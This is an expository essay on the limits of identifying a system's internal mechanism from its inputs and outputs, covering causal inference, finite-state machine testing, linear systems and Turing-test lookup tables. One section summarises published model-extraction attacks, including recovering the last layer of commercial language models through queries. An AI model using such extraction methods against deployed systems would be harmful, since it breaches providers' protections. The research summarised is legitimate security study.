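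The theorem concerns experiments and counterfactuals, so someone who only observes is no better off than an experimenter. Ibeling and Icard also prove that observational data never determine all the effects of interventions, so there are no exceptions to check for.

### Which causal graphs fit the same observations?

Even so, watching can rule out some causal structures. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. We will assume for now that there are no hidden common causes, and add a third lamp, Z, to the panel. If X drives Z and Z drives Y, then X and Y are correlated, but once we know whether Z is on, also knowing whether X is on doesn't help us predict Y. X and Y are then independent conditional on Z. The same holds if Y drives Z and Z drives X, or if Z drives both X and Y.

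Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring the directions of the arrows, and if the same pairs of unlinked variables send arrows into a common effect. The three arrangements just described meet both conditions, but they imply different effects of interventions. Suppose each link copies its input with a 10% fault rate and the lamp at the start of the chain is on half the time. If the chain runs from X to Y, forcing X on turns Y on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, where the second term is the chance that two faults cancel. If the chain runs from Y to X, forcing X on leaves the probability that Y is on at 0.5. Bareinboim and colleagues use this pair of chains to show that a graph of conditional independences alone can't support causal conclusions.

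A graph in which X and Y both send arrows into Z is not equivalent to these. It implies that X and Y are independent, but it allows them to become dependent once we know Z. If Z lights exactly when X or Y is on, and we see Z lit and X off, then Y must be on. An observer who finds that X and Y are correlated can rule this graph out, because data refute a graph by showing a dependence where the graph implies independence. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independence, so data can never refute it in this way. With only two lamps, X → Y and Y → X are both graphs of this kind, and a correlation rules out only the graph with no arrow.

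A very large number of wirings can fit the same observations. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers systems that correspond to a panel of n lamps in which a coin flip sets one lamp and each of the others exactly copies one other lamp, without loops. The lamps are always all on or all off. There are nⁿ⁻¹ such wirings, which is a billion for ten lamps, and they all produce the same observations. Forcing one lamp off also turns off the lamps that copy it, directly or through others, while the rest are still on half the time. Doing this to each lamp in turn reveals the wiring. A later section covers how many experiments a causal graph needs in general.

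These wirings don't link the same pairs of lamps, so most are not Markov equivalent. Their data match because exact copying creates independences that the graphs do not imply: once we know the state of any one lamp, we know the states of the others. Emadi shows that anyone who knows the graph can work out the effects of interventions from observations if the noise in each variable is independent and every combination of values is possible. If there are hidden common causes, knowing the graph may not be enough to work out these effects from observations.

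### Assumptions that recover the direction

An observer can narrow the possibilities by assuming *faithfulness*, which rules out such accidental independences. Under this assumption, the data contain no conditional independences except those that the graph implies. Suppose that X and Y are independent, each is correlated with Z, and there are no hidden common causes. Faithfulness then implies that X and Y are both causes of Z, so the observer has learned the direction of two causal links without intervening.

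The exclusive-or circuit is a simple counterexample to faithfulness. If two independent fair coins set its inputs a and b, its output is on half the time whatever a is, and half the time whatever b is. An observer who looked at one input at a time would find no correlation and might conclude that neither was connected to the output. A thermostat can also hide causal connections. On cold days the heater runs more and the room stays at 20 degrees, so room temperature may show no correlation with the weather or the heater, although both affect it.

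Ibeling and Icard mention a known result that, for any given graph, violations of faithfulness have measure zero. Violations can still arise by design, because a thermostat's designer aims to make opposing effects cancel. Effects that nearly cancel also cause problems, since a weak correlation looks like no correlation when data are limited.

Faithfulness can't determine the direction of causation between two correlated lamps, because neither direction implies any independence. An observer can instead assume something about the form of the equations. Suppose X is the roll of a fair die and Y = X + N, where N is 0 or 1 depending on a coin flip that is independent of X. X can't be written as a function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. When Y is 1, X can only be 1, but when Y is 4, X can be 3 or 4, so the noise would have one possible value in the first case and two in the second. If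 we assume that one variable causes the other and that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, then X must be the cause.

This is an *additive-noise* model, and it doesn't always reveal which variable is the cause. If the relation is linear and both the cause and the noise follow the Gaussian bell curve, the equation can be reversed and the noise will still be independent of the supposed cause. But if the equations are linear and the noises are independent and non-Gaussian, observation alone is enough to recover the whole model. Ibeling and Icard cite this result as an example of what strong assumptions make possible.

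The assumption about form can also be wrong without any sign of it in the data. A machine might pick Y first, with the same frequencies as before, and then flip a coin to set X to Y or Y − 1. The exceptions are that X is always 1 when Y is 1 and always 6 when Y is 7. This produces the same data as the die, but now Y causes X. A hidden die could also set X exactly and Y with the coin's noise, in which case neither causes the other. In both cases the additive-noise method would wrongly identify X as the cause. The method gives no answer for the original two lamps, because the fault fits equally well in either direction.

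### Refuting a model that observation cannot confirm

If none of these assumptions seems safe, an observer can still narrow the answer to a range, as with the survey that had missing answers. X and Y are both on in 0.45 of all cases, and the half with X off could add anything from 0 to 0.5. So P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. This range excludes none of the three original wirings, which predict 0.9 or 0.5.

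Cornish and colleagues extend this reasoning to sequences of treatments. They call a digital twin *interventionally correct* if, for each starting condition and each sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have under those actions. They prove that hospital records alone cannot certify this, however many there are. Their proof changes what would have happened under a given treatment to patients who received a different one, which leaves every record the same.

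To certify a twin anyway, researchers usually assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A randomised trial guarantees this, but it is seldom true of ordinary records. Cornish and colleagues use a fleet of cars to illustrate the danger. Braking hard stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers who know that their pads are old avoid braking hard, and the data don't record the age of the pads. A twin that treats every car as having new pads will match the data on hard braking, while a correct twin will not.

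Cornish and colleagues do without the assumption by trying only to refute the twin. For a measurement such as the level of chloride in the blood, they work out the range in which its average must lie under a given sequence of treatments. As a fraction of the full scale, this range has width

1 − (proportion of patients who followed the sequence).

For the lamps this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the distance from 0.45 to 0.95. Few patients follow any particular long sequence of treatments, so for long sequences the range covers almost the whole scale. The method therefore uses narrower groups, such as women in a certain age band whose chloride stayed above the median for as long as their treatment matched the sequence, because a larger share of such a group may have followed the sequence to the end. Cornish and colleagues prove that the resulting range is valid and that nobody can narrow it without adding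 assumptions. They reject a prediction only if it falls outside the range by more than sampling error could explain.

They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They set aside 583 records for choosing hypotheses and used the other 11,094 for testing. The treatments were hourly doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, each at five levels, over the first four hours of intensive care. With 26,115 simulated patient histories, they tested 1,442 hypotheses and kept the probability of even one false rejection to 5%. They rejected 85, spread over nine of the measurements. The table gives some of the results:

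| Measurement | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium in the blood | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium in the blood | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |
| Heart rate | 162 | 0 |
| Respiration rate | 172 | 0 |

Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. One possible reason is that the researchers could enter each patient's own starting heart rate, blood pressure and respiration rate, but blood chemistry and skin temperature started at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 were for measurements that started at a default. The absence of rejections for heart rate does not prove that Pulse's heart-rate predictions are correct.

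Cornish and colleagues rejected 85 hypotheses in their main analysis, but only 22 of 690 when they repeated it without using any recorded patient information to narrow the groups. A less cautious way of allowing for sampling error, which relies on approximations that hold for large samples, raised the number of rejections in the main analysis to 281.

Comparing the twin's averages directly with the recorded ones would have been misleading. Cornish and colleagues tested two sets of predictions for bicarbonate in the blood, and the test rejected a prediction from the set that looked closer to the records but none from the set that looked further away. A recorded average describes only the patients who received the treatment, whereas the range also allows for what might have happened to everyone else.

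## How much more can be learned by choosing the inputs?

Someone who chooses a system's inputs can create situations that someone who only watches might never see. The exclusive-or circuits had only four possible situations, because their output depended only on the current inputs. In other systems, the output also depends on what happened earlier. *Experiments with Finite State Machines* (Saranakomana, 1975) gives the example of a light with a pull cord, which the same pull turns on one time and off the next.

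A *finite-state machine* is a simple model of such a system. It has a finite set of internal states and a table that lists the output and next state for each combination of state and input. In an experiment, an examiner feeds in a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. Even with two possible inputs, there are infinitely many sequences, so no examiner can try them all.

### Moore's theorem

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward F. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results. Some further experiment can tell the two machines apart.

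The proof works by building the other machine. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the example of a turnstile. It starts out locked, and a push then meets a locked bar. A coin produces no visible response but unlocks the turnstile, so that the next push lets someone through. We will assume that it then locks again. Suppose that an examiner has tried k inputs and the turnstile has responded correctly to all of them. We can build a rival as follows:

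1. Add a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one with each input.
2. While the counter is below k, the rival responds exactly as the turnstile would.
3. When the counter reaches k, the rival jams, and every later push meets a locked bar.

The rival gives the right response to each of the k inputs. After that, a coin and a push no longer let anyone through, so it is a different machine. It needs at most 2k + 1 states, one for each combination of a counter value with "locked" or "unlocked" and one for "jammed", so 201 are enough for a test of 100 inputs. A longer test only requires a bigger counter. If the examiner can reset the machine and run many separate tests, k is the length of the longest one, since a reset also returns the counter to 0. The same construction works for any machine with at least two possible outputs.

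Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, points out that experiments can put a lower limit on the number of states but never an upper one. A turnstile that responds to a push in two different ways has at least two states, but no test can show that it has only two. Fields applies this to physics as well, where a finite set of observations can show that a system has certain degrees of freedom, but not that it has no others. Researchers can still build and test a model, but the observations cannot justify assuming that it is complete.

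The rival is plausible because it resembles an ordinary software fault, in which a program fails once a counter overflows. A later section covers systems that change their behaviour because they detect a test.

### An input can destroy information

Each input may also change the machine's state, and Moore showed that this can make a question unanswerable even for an examiner who has the machine's full table. Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, reproduce his example, which displays an output that depends only on its current state:

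| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine starts in state 1 and the examiner wants to find this out. The display shows 0, so the starting state could be 1, 2 or 3. If the first input is 0, the machine moves to state 4, but it would have done the same from state 3, so no later observation can distinguish those two starting states. If the first input is 1, it moves to state 3, as it would have done from state 2. Either input rules out one alternative and makes it impossible to rule out the other.

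Calude and Calude describe this as a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the machine does have a definite starting state, which anyone could see by opening it. A second copy in the same state would also solve the problem, because the examiner could try 0 on one copy and 1 on the other.

### What a limit on the number of states adds

Moore's rival machine needs more states as the test gets longer. If the examiner knows that the box has at most n states, a long enough test rules out every such rival.

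The turnstile, for example, has two inputs and three visible responses (nothing, a locked bar, a free bar). A two-state machine with these inputs and responses has four entries in its table, one for each combination of state and input. Each entry specifies one of two next states and one of three responses, which gives six possibilities. There are therefore 6⁴ = 1,296 possible tables, so the examiner has a finite list of candidates.

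Saranakomana describes a sorting procedure that shows how long a test must be to separate any two candidates that behave differently. The procedure lists the states of both machines, up to 2n in total, and groups together those that give the same immediate output for every input. It then splits any group in which some input leads different members to different groups, and repeats this until nothing changes. Every round before the last adds at least one group, and there cannot be more groups than states, so two states that ever differ in output will do so within 2n − 1 inputs.

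For two-state machines, sequences of three inputs are enough. If the box has a reset that reliably returns it to its starting state, the examiner can try all 2³ = 8 such sequences and then predict the box's response to a sequence of any length. For a limit of ten states, the same method requires 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sequences.

Yannakakis's talk on testing state machines, *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, lists two further conditions for identifying a machine. One is that the machine is *strongly connected*, which means that any state can be reached from any other by some sequence of inputs. Without this, a single input can make some states permanently unreachable. For example, if a locked turnstile jams permanently when pushed, an examiner who pushes it first will never learn what a coin would have done. A reliable reset can replace this condition, but then the examiner learns only about states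 reachable from the starting state.

The other condition is that the machine is *reduced*, meaning that no two of its states behave the same in all circumstances. Testing cannot separate states that do. Saranakomana works through a machine with nine states. The first round of sorting puts states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 in one group and 2, 4, 6 and 9 in another. The second round separates state 9, the third separates state 6, and the fourth separates 5 and 7 from 1, 3 and 8. The fifth changes nothing, which leaves a five-state machine with the same behaviour as the original.

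An examiner who experiments on the nine-state machine will therefore arrive at the five-state one. According to Calude and Calude, this *minimal* machine is unique apart from the names of its states. This uniqueness makes the positive result strong, but it does not show that the box was built with five states.

*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes a classical theorem by Myhill and Nerode. Under this theorem, two input histories are equivalent if every possible continuation would produce the same outputs after either one, and the minimal machine has one state for each class of equivalent histories. The minimal machine therefore summarises the input–output function. The two exclusive-or circuits both have a single-state minimal machine, since their past inputs never matter, so this kind of identification cannot distinguish them. Likewise, the networks that He and colleagues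 trained to track odd and even all have the same two-state minimal machine, although they did not all carry the answer in the same number of units.

### Checking a box against a reference machine

Often the examiner already has a reference machine and wants to know whether the box behaves like it. Engineers call this *conformance testing*. The classic procedure is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s.

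Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate it with a machine that reads the letters a and b and accepts a word if its last letter but one is an a. We can picture acceptance as a lamp that comes on. The machine has four states, and a short word leads to each:

| Word so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | off | off |
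| a | off | on |
| aa | on | on |
| ab | on | off |

The four words in the first column make up the *state cover*, P, because together they reach every state. The other two columns correspond to two endings, "add nothing" and "add an a", which make up the *characterisation set*, W. These endings are enough to tell the four states apart, since no two rows of the table are the same. If the examiner allows for a box with up to k more states than the reference machine, the tests are

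T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

that is, every word that consists of a word from P, then up to k + 1 arbitrary letters, then an ending from W.

Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, prove in two steps that these tests are sufficient. If the box gives the right results for the words in P followed by the endings in W, then the words in P must lead to four different states of the box. That leaves at most k others, so every state the box can reach is at most k letters away from one of the four. The words in P followed by up to k letters therefore reach every such state. Adding one more letter tries every transition out of these states, and the endings check where each one leads.

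For this machine, the number of different tests is 15 · 2ᵏ − 1:

| Extra states allowed (k) | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 2 | 59 |
| 5 | 479 |
| 10 | 15,359 |
| 20 | 15,728,639 |

If k is too small, the tests can miss a fault. For example, a faulty machine might have a fifth state, which it enters whenever the correct machine would read a b and stay in its starting state. From the fifth state, an a has its usual effect, but another b turns the lamp on. This machine passes all 14 tests for k = 0, although its lamp wrongly comes on after bb. The 29 tests for k = 1 include bb, so they detect the fault.

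With d possible inputs instead of two, each extra state multiplies the number of tests by about d. In *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, Larrauri and Bloem (2022) give a bound proportional to n²dᵏ⁺¹ for a reference machine with n states and up to k extra states, and note that no method does better in the worst case. The worst case is a combination lock, an example Moore introduced. The extra states form a chain, the right input moves the machine one step along it, and a wrong input sends it back to the start. With ten possible inputs at each step and a six-step combination, the examiner may have to try a million combinations.

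Knowledge about the system can reduce the number of tests. Kruger and colleagues consider a coffee machine that takes a one-euro coin and has buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. In the hypothesis they want to check, the espresso and tea buttons never change the machine's state. With k = 2, the W-method produces 112 tests. If the examiner leaves these two buttons out of the middle part of each test, 12 remain, including one that refutes the hypothesis (insert a euro twice, then ask for coffee twice). But the smaller set is complete only if these buttons aren't needed to reach new states, and an examiner outside the machine cannot check that.

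A small limit on the number of extra states is hard to justify for a real system because, as Vaandrager and Melse observe, adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the box is at most k inputs away from a state that the words in P reach. The second step of the proof relies only on this assumption, so the same tests cover many more machines. In the example with k = 5, the new assumption raises the maximum size of the boxes covered by the 479 tests from nine states to 159. This seems a real improvement, because bugs often lie a few steps away from normal use, but the tests still do not cover a combination lock with more than five steps.

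### Learning a machine without a reference

If there is no reference machine, the examiner can try to construct one from the box's responses. The best-known method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks for the result of a particular word, which the examiner can also get by running the box. In an *equivalence query*, the examiner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a word that the proposed machine gets wrong.

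The learner keeps its results in what *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) calls an observation table, with a row for each beginning of a word and a column for each ending. Rows with the same entries count as the same state until something shows otherwise. On the lamp example, a run could go like this:

1. The learner tries the empty word, a and b. The lamp is off each time, so it proposes a machine with one state whose lamp never comes on.
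2. The teacher replies that this is wrong for aa.
3. The learner adds rows for a and aa. The empty word and a both leave the lamp off, but one more a turns it on only in the second case. They must be different states, so the learner adds a column for "one more a".
4. The row for ab now matches none of the others and becomes a fourth state. Every other one-letter extension matches an existing row, so the learner proposes a machine with four states.

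The learner's table now has the same four rows and two columns as the W-method table above, and the learner has tried exactly the 14 words that the W-method prescribes for k = 0. The faulty five-state machine gives the same results on all 14. A learner examining that machine would therefore propose the same four states, and would discover its mistake only because the teacher replied "bb".

This is why L* needs the teacher. Yannakakis notes that Angluin's algorithm takes polynomial time for machines with a reset, even though identifying a combination lock from tests alone can take exponentially many tests. The learner avoids this search because, when it proposes a machine that never opens, the teacher has to supply a word that opens the lock, which is the combination.

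Nobody has such a teacher for a real black box. One substitute is to compare the proposed machine with the box on randomly chosen words. If they agree on 300 words, we can be about 95% confident that they differ on less than 1% of words drawn in the same way, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But if the box is a lock that opens for one word in a million, a proposed machine that never opens would almost certainly pass. The other substitute is conformance testing, which again requires the limit on extra states. Without that limit, as *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) explains, the learned machine is guaranteed to match the system only on the sequences the learner has tried.

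The method is still useful in practice. Kruger and colleagues list applications to security protocols, smart cards and old software whose design nobody documented. An engineer who finds a suspicious transition in the learned machine can test it on the real system, so the model doesn't have to be complete for this purpose.

### Linear systems

In many physical systems the state consists of quantities that vary continuously, such as temperatures or voltages. The standard simple model is a linear system. With u for the input, y for the output and x for a list of n internal quantities, it has the form

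x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)
y(t) = C x(t)

where A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers (matrices). If the system starts with x = 0 and receives a single input of size 1, the output t steps later is CAᵗ⁻¹B. These values determine the response to every other input, because the responses to separate inputs add up.

Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) showed that input–output data determine only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. A part is controllable if the input can steer it and observable if it affects the output. Suppose an examiner can pour water into some leaky tanks and read a meter that shows the total amount in the tanks connected to it. A tank that receives water but has no connection to the meter is not observable. A tank that is connected but starts out empty and never receives water is not controllable. Removing both tanks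 would not change the readings.

The remaining part is still not fully determined. Suppose that two tanks each receive one litre per input, that the first keeps half of its water from one minute to the next, and that the second keeps a fifth. Their equations are

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.2 x₂(t) + u(t)
y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

An engineer could also build an electronic circuit with two voltages, s and d, that obey

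s(t+1) = 0.35 s(t) + 0.15 d(t) + 2u(t)
d(t+1) = 0.15 s(t) + 0.35 d(t)
y(t) = s(t)

After a single input, the outputs of both devices begin 2, 0.7, 0.29, 0.133. Their outputs also match for every other input, because the second set of equations is the first rewritten with s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. But the causal relations differ. Adding water to one tank doesn't affect the other tank, while raising either voltage changes the other voltage one step later.

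In general, any invertible matrix T gives an equivalent system with the matrices TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹, because the T's cancel:

CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)ᵗ⁻¹TB = CAᵗ⁻¹B

Two minimal finite-state machines with the same behaviour differ only in the names of their states. The ambiguity is greater here because a change of coordinates can create or remove causal links between the internal variables.

The positive result again depends on a limit, this time on the number of internal quantities. If the system has at most n of them and there is no noise, the first 2n outputs after a single input determine its behaviour. The four readings above fit the rule y(t+2) = 0.7 y(t+1) − 0.1 y(t), which implies the two rates of decay, 0.5 and 0.2. Without a limit on n, the readings could not rule out a long pipe that returns some of the water an hour later, which is the same problem as Moore's jamming turnstile.

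### Recovering the weights of a neural network

The results for neural networks go further, because in some cases the outputs determine the internal parts almost completely. Many networks consist of ReLU units. Such a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with one input and one such unit might compute

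y = 3 · max(0, 2x − 4)

This gives the same outputs as y = 6 · max(0, x − 2), because halving what goes into a unit and doubling the weight on what comes out cancel each other. The outputs also don't reveal the order in which a layer's units are listed. The question is whether reordering and rescaling units are the only changes that leave every output the same.

Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) proves a similar result for networks whose units apply the smooth function tanh. The outputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and all the weights, up to reordering the units and flipping signs, which takes the place of rescaling for tanh. The proof assumes we know the output exactly for every input and the weights avoid certain coincidences, such as two units in a layer having the same constant.

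ReLU networks have more exceptions. These two networks both compute y = x:

y = 1 + max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x)
y = 3 + max(0, x − 3) − max(0, 3 − x)

In each network, the two units switch at the same point, x = 1 or x = 3, and their effects on the slope cancel there. No permuting or rescaling turns one network into the other. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, considered networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it. They proved that every such architecture includes some networks whose outputs fix the weights up to permuting and rescaling, provided that a negligible set of special cases is excluded from the networks they are compared with. The result does not show that any particular trained network is one of these.

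Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks*, turned the idea into a procedure and demonstrated it on small networks. The output of a ReLU network is a straight-line function of its inputs except where some unit switches on or off, so the examiner can look for the points where the slope changes. For a unit in the first layer, these points form a flat boundary across the space of inputs. For a unit in a later layer, the boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit. By tracing the boundaries, the examiner can work out which layer each unit is in and recover its weights. The procedure requires precise outputs, free choice of inputs, and reachable boundaries that cross each other. It cannot find a unit that never switches within the allowed inputs.

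Later work extended this to larger networks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered a network with 100,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. They used about three million queries, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about three parts in a hundred million. One step of their method, finding the sign of each unit's weights, took exponentially long for networks with many units per layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found these signs in polynomial time and applied their method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights.

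The published results for commercial language models are much more limited. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars. This layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments. The scores can vary in only h independent ways, however many sets are collected, so the researchers could work out that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They recovered the layer only up to a change of coordinates, as in the linear case, and learned nothing about the weights of earlier layers.

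An examiner who recovers all the weights has in effect gained white-box access to a copy of the network, and can observe the effects of changing the copy's internal values. Choosing inputs could never achieve this for the exclusive-or circuits. The difference is that the examiner already knows the box contains a network of a certain type. If it contained some other program with the same outputs, such as a lookup table, a successful extraction would describe units that do not exist.

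### The assumption behind each positive result

Each positive result relies on an assumption about the inside of the box, and each has rivals that become possible without it:

| Result | What the outputs settle | Assumption | Rival if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a machine | The minimal machine, up to names | A limit on the number of states, plus strong connection or a reset | A turnstile that jams after the test |
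| W-method | Agreement with the reference machine | Few extra states, or none far from the known ones | A combination lock that is longer than the tests allow for |
| L* | The minimal machine, up to names | A teacher who can find any error | The five-state machine that fails on bb |
| Linear systems | The controllable and observable part, up to coordinates | Linear equations and a limit on the number of internal quantities | A pipe with a long delay |
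| Network weights | The weights, up to permuting and rescaling (or flipping signs) | A known type of network without special coincidences | Units whose effects cancel |

In the first four rows, even a correct assumption gives only a compact description of the input–output function. The outputs identify internal parts only in the last row, where the assumption already specifies what kind of parts there are. Tests can sometimes refute these assumptions, for example by revealing more states than the limit allows. But Moore's theorem shows that tests cannot confirm a limit on the number of states, so the examiner has to get it from knowledge of how the box was built or from looking inside.

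## Do limits on size and speed narrow down the possible mechanisms?

Tests alone cannot put an upper limit on the number of states in a box, but measuring its size can, because physics limits how much information a box of a given size can store. An examiner can therefore rule out some mechanisms without opening the box. This works only if the box gets no help from outside. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. He seems to play brilliantly, but we cannot learn how he does it from the size of his brain.

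### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's paper is best known for describing a machine designed to pass the Turing test, though nobody could build it. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines programmers who go through everything a judge could type in an hour and write one sensible reply for each point in each conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and types the stored reply. It would answer anything as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

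To estimate the table's size, Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of stored replies depends on the judge's 50 sentences alone. After k of these it is about 10¹⁵ᵏ:

| Sentences from the judge | Replies in the table | Comparison |
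|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | Would fit in a large data centre |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | Far more than all the world's storage could hold |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | More than the atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰) |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | The full hour |

If the examiner knows that the box is no bigger than a data centre, she can rule out a lookup table that covers everything the judge could say in two sentences. McDermott (2013) gets much larger numbers in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* by letting the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. Even if the judge has to use mostly the 10,000 most common words, there are about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, so it could not hold a reply to every possible first message even if each reply took up only one cubic Planck length, which is far smaller than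 any atom.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a test a store of a given size could pass. He estimates that English carries about 5 bits of information per word. At 200 words a minute, that is 16.7 bits per second, so after t seconds there are about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations. If each needs at least one bit of storage, a store of C bits can last for at most

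t = log₂(C) / 16.7 seconds.

A sphere with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would run out of replies after 5.6 seconds. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every cubic Planck length, would last 37 seconds, or 27 if the replies must arrive in time and can travel no faster than light. Doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds.

Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) states that it assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics. But its calculation also assumes that the table is complete, and an incomplete table can pass a particular test. If the examiner always uses the same published list of 10,000 questions, a table with 10,000 entries is enough. The size limit therefore has to be combined with questions that the builder could not predict. A table that covers one question in a thousand will have answers to all three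 randomly chosen questions only once in a billion tests.

Block answers the objection that his machine would be too large by saying that it only has to be logically possible. This is fair, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and an imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. But the logical possibility of such a machine is no reason to suspect that a real system contains the table.

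### What remains after excluding the table

A complete lookup table needs a separate entry for each input. According to the post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, such a table keeps growing with the number of entries even under the most efficient coding. A program that computes the function does not have to grow. For example, there are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, but a pocket calculator can multiply any pair by long multiplication.

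If the calculator gives the right product for randomly chosen pairs, it does not contain all 10²⁰ answers. But it may still contain a smaller table, since long multiplication can use a stored list of the 100 products of single digits. It may also contain an exception that makes it give a wrong answer for one particular pair. This takes about 40 more digits of storage, 20 to recognise the pair and 20 for the answer. No realistic size limit excludes such an exception, and a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of revealing it.

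Conversation also allows such mixtures. McDermott considers a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. Block's table needs a separate set of entries for every possible name, but a program can store the name in memory and use one set for all names. Block suggests combining a fairly small table with tricks like those of ELIZA, an early program that responded to key words in the user's message. McDermott doubts that a few tricks would be enough, and thinks that anyone who shrank the table sufficiently would have solved hard problems in artificial intelligence. A present-day language model can respond to far more messages than it has weights, so it cannot be storing a separate reply to each, though it may have memorised some of its answers.

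The boundary between lookup tables and computation isn't obvious. One reader of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* asked about a program that computes something simple, such as the remainder after dividing the input by N, and then looks up the result in a table. The author replied that there is a spectrum, but that in a lookup table, even a compressed one, we can point to a row for each input. That definition seems workable, but checking it requires looking inside the program.

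Block also describes a machine that would imitate someone by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. It might be impossible to build, but its size does not grow with the length of the conversation, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. A size limit that rules out the table for conversations longer than a few seconds could therefore allow this machine to run for a year. Block thinks this machine would not be intelligent either, which is more controversial than his verdict on the table.

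Even a strict size limit can leave different mechanisms for the same function. It makes the number of candidates finite, but a limit of one gigabyte still allows about 2 to the power of 8 billion different files. The exclusive-or circuits show the problem on a small scale. Circuit A has four gates and circuit B has five, so a limit of four excludes B. But it does not exclude this circuit, in which each NAND gate gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1:

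w = a NAND b
p = a NAND w
q = b NAND w
y = p NAND q

Forcing p to 1 makes the outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 equal to 0, 1, 0 and 0, respectively. No inner wire of circuit A has that effect when forced.

### Does agent-like behaviour require an agent somewhere?

In 2019 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He roughly described such an architecture as a system that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. A chess program that examines possible moves is a simple example.

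A lookup table of good chess moves plays well without searching, but Garrabrant did not count it as a direct counterexample. Perhaps the only practical way to fill in the table is to run a chess program, or something similar, on each position. A program that prints every possible table would not avoid this, because something would have to pick out the good one. He therefore conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

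Block's machine fits the conjecture, since a team of intelligent programmers wrote the replies. McDermott points out that if someone had a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could instead produce the table by working out the model's replies in advance. He argues that we should then attribute to the table whatever mental states we attributed to the model, which is the opposite of Block's conclusion. In both cases, the table's good replies come from something more complicated than a table.

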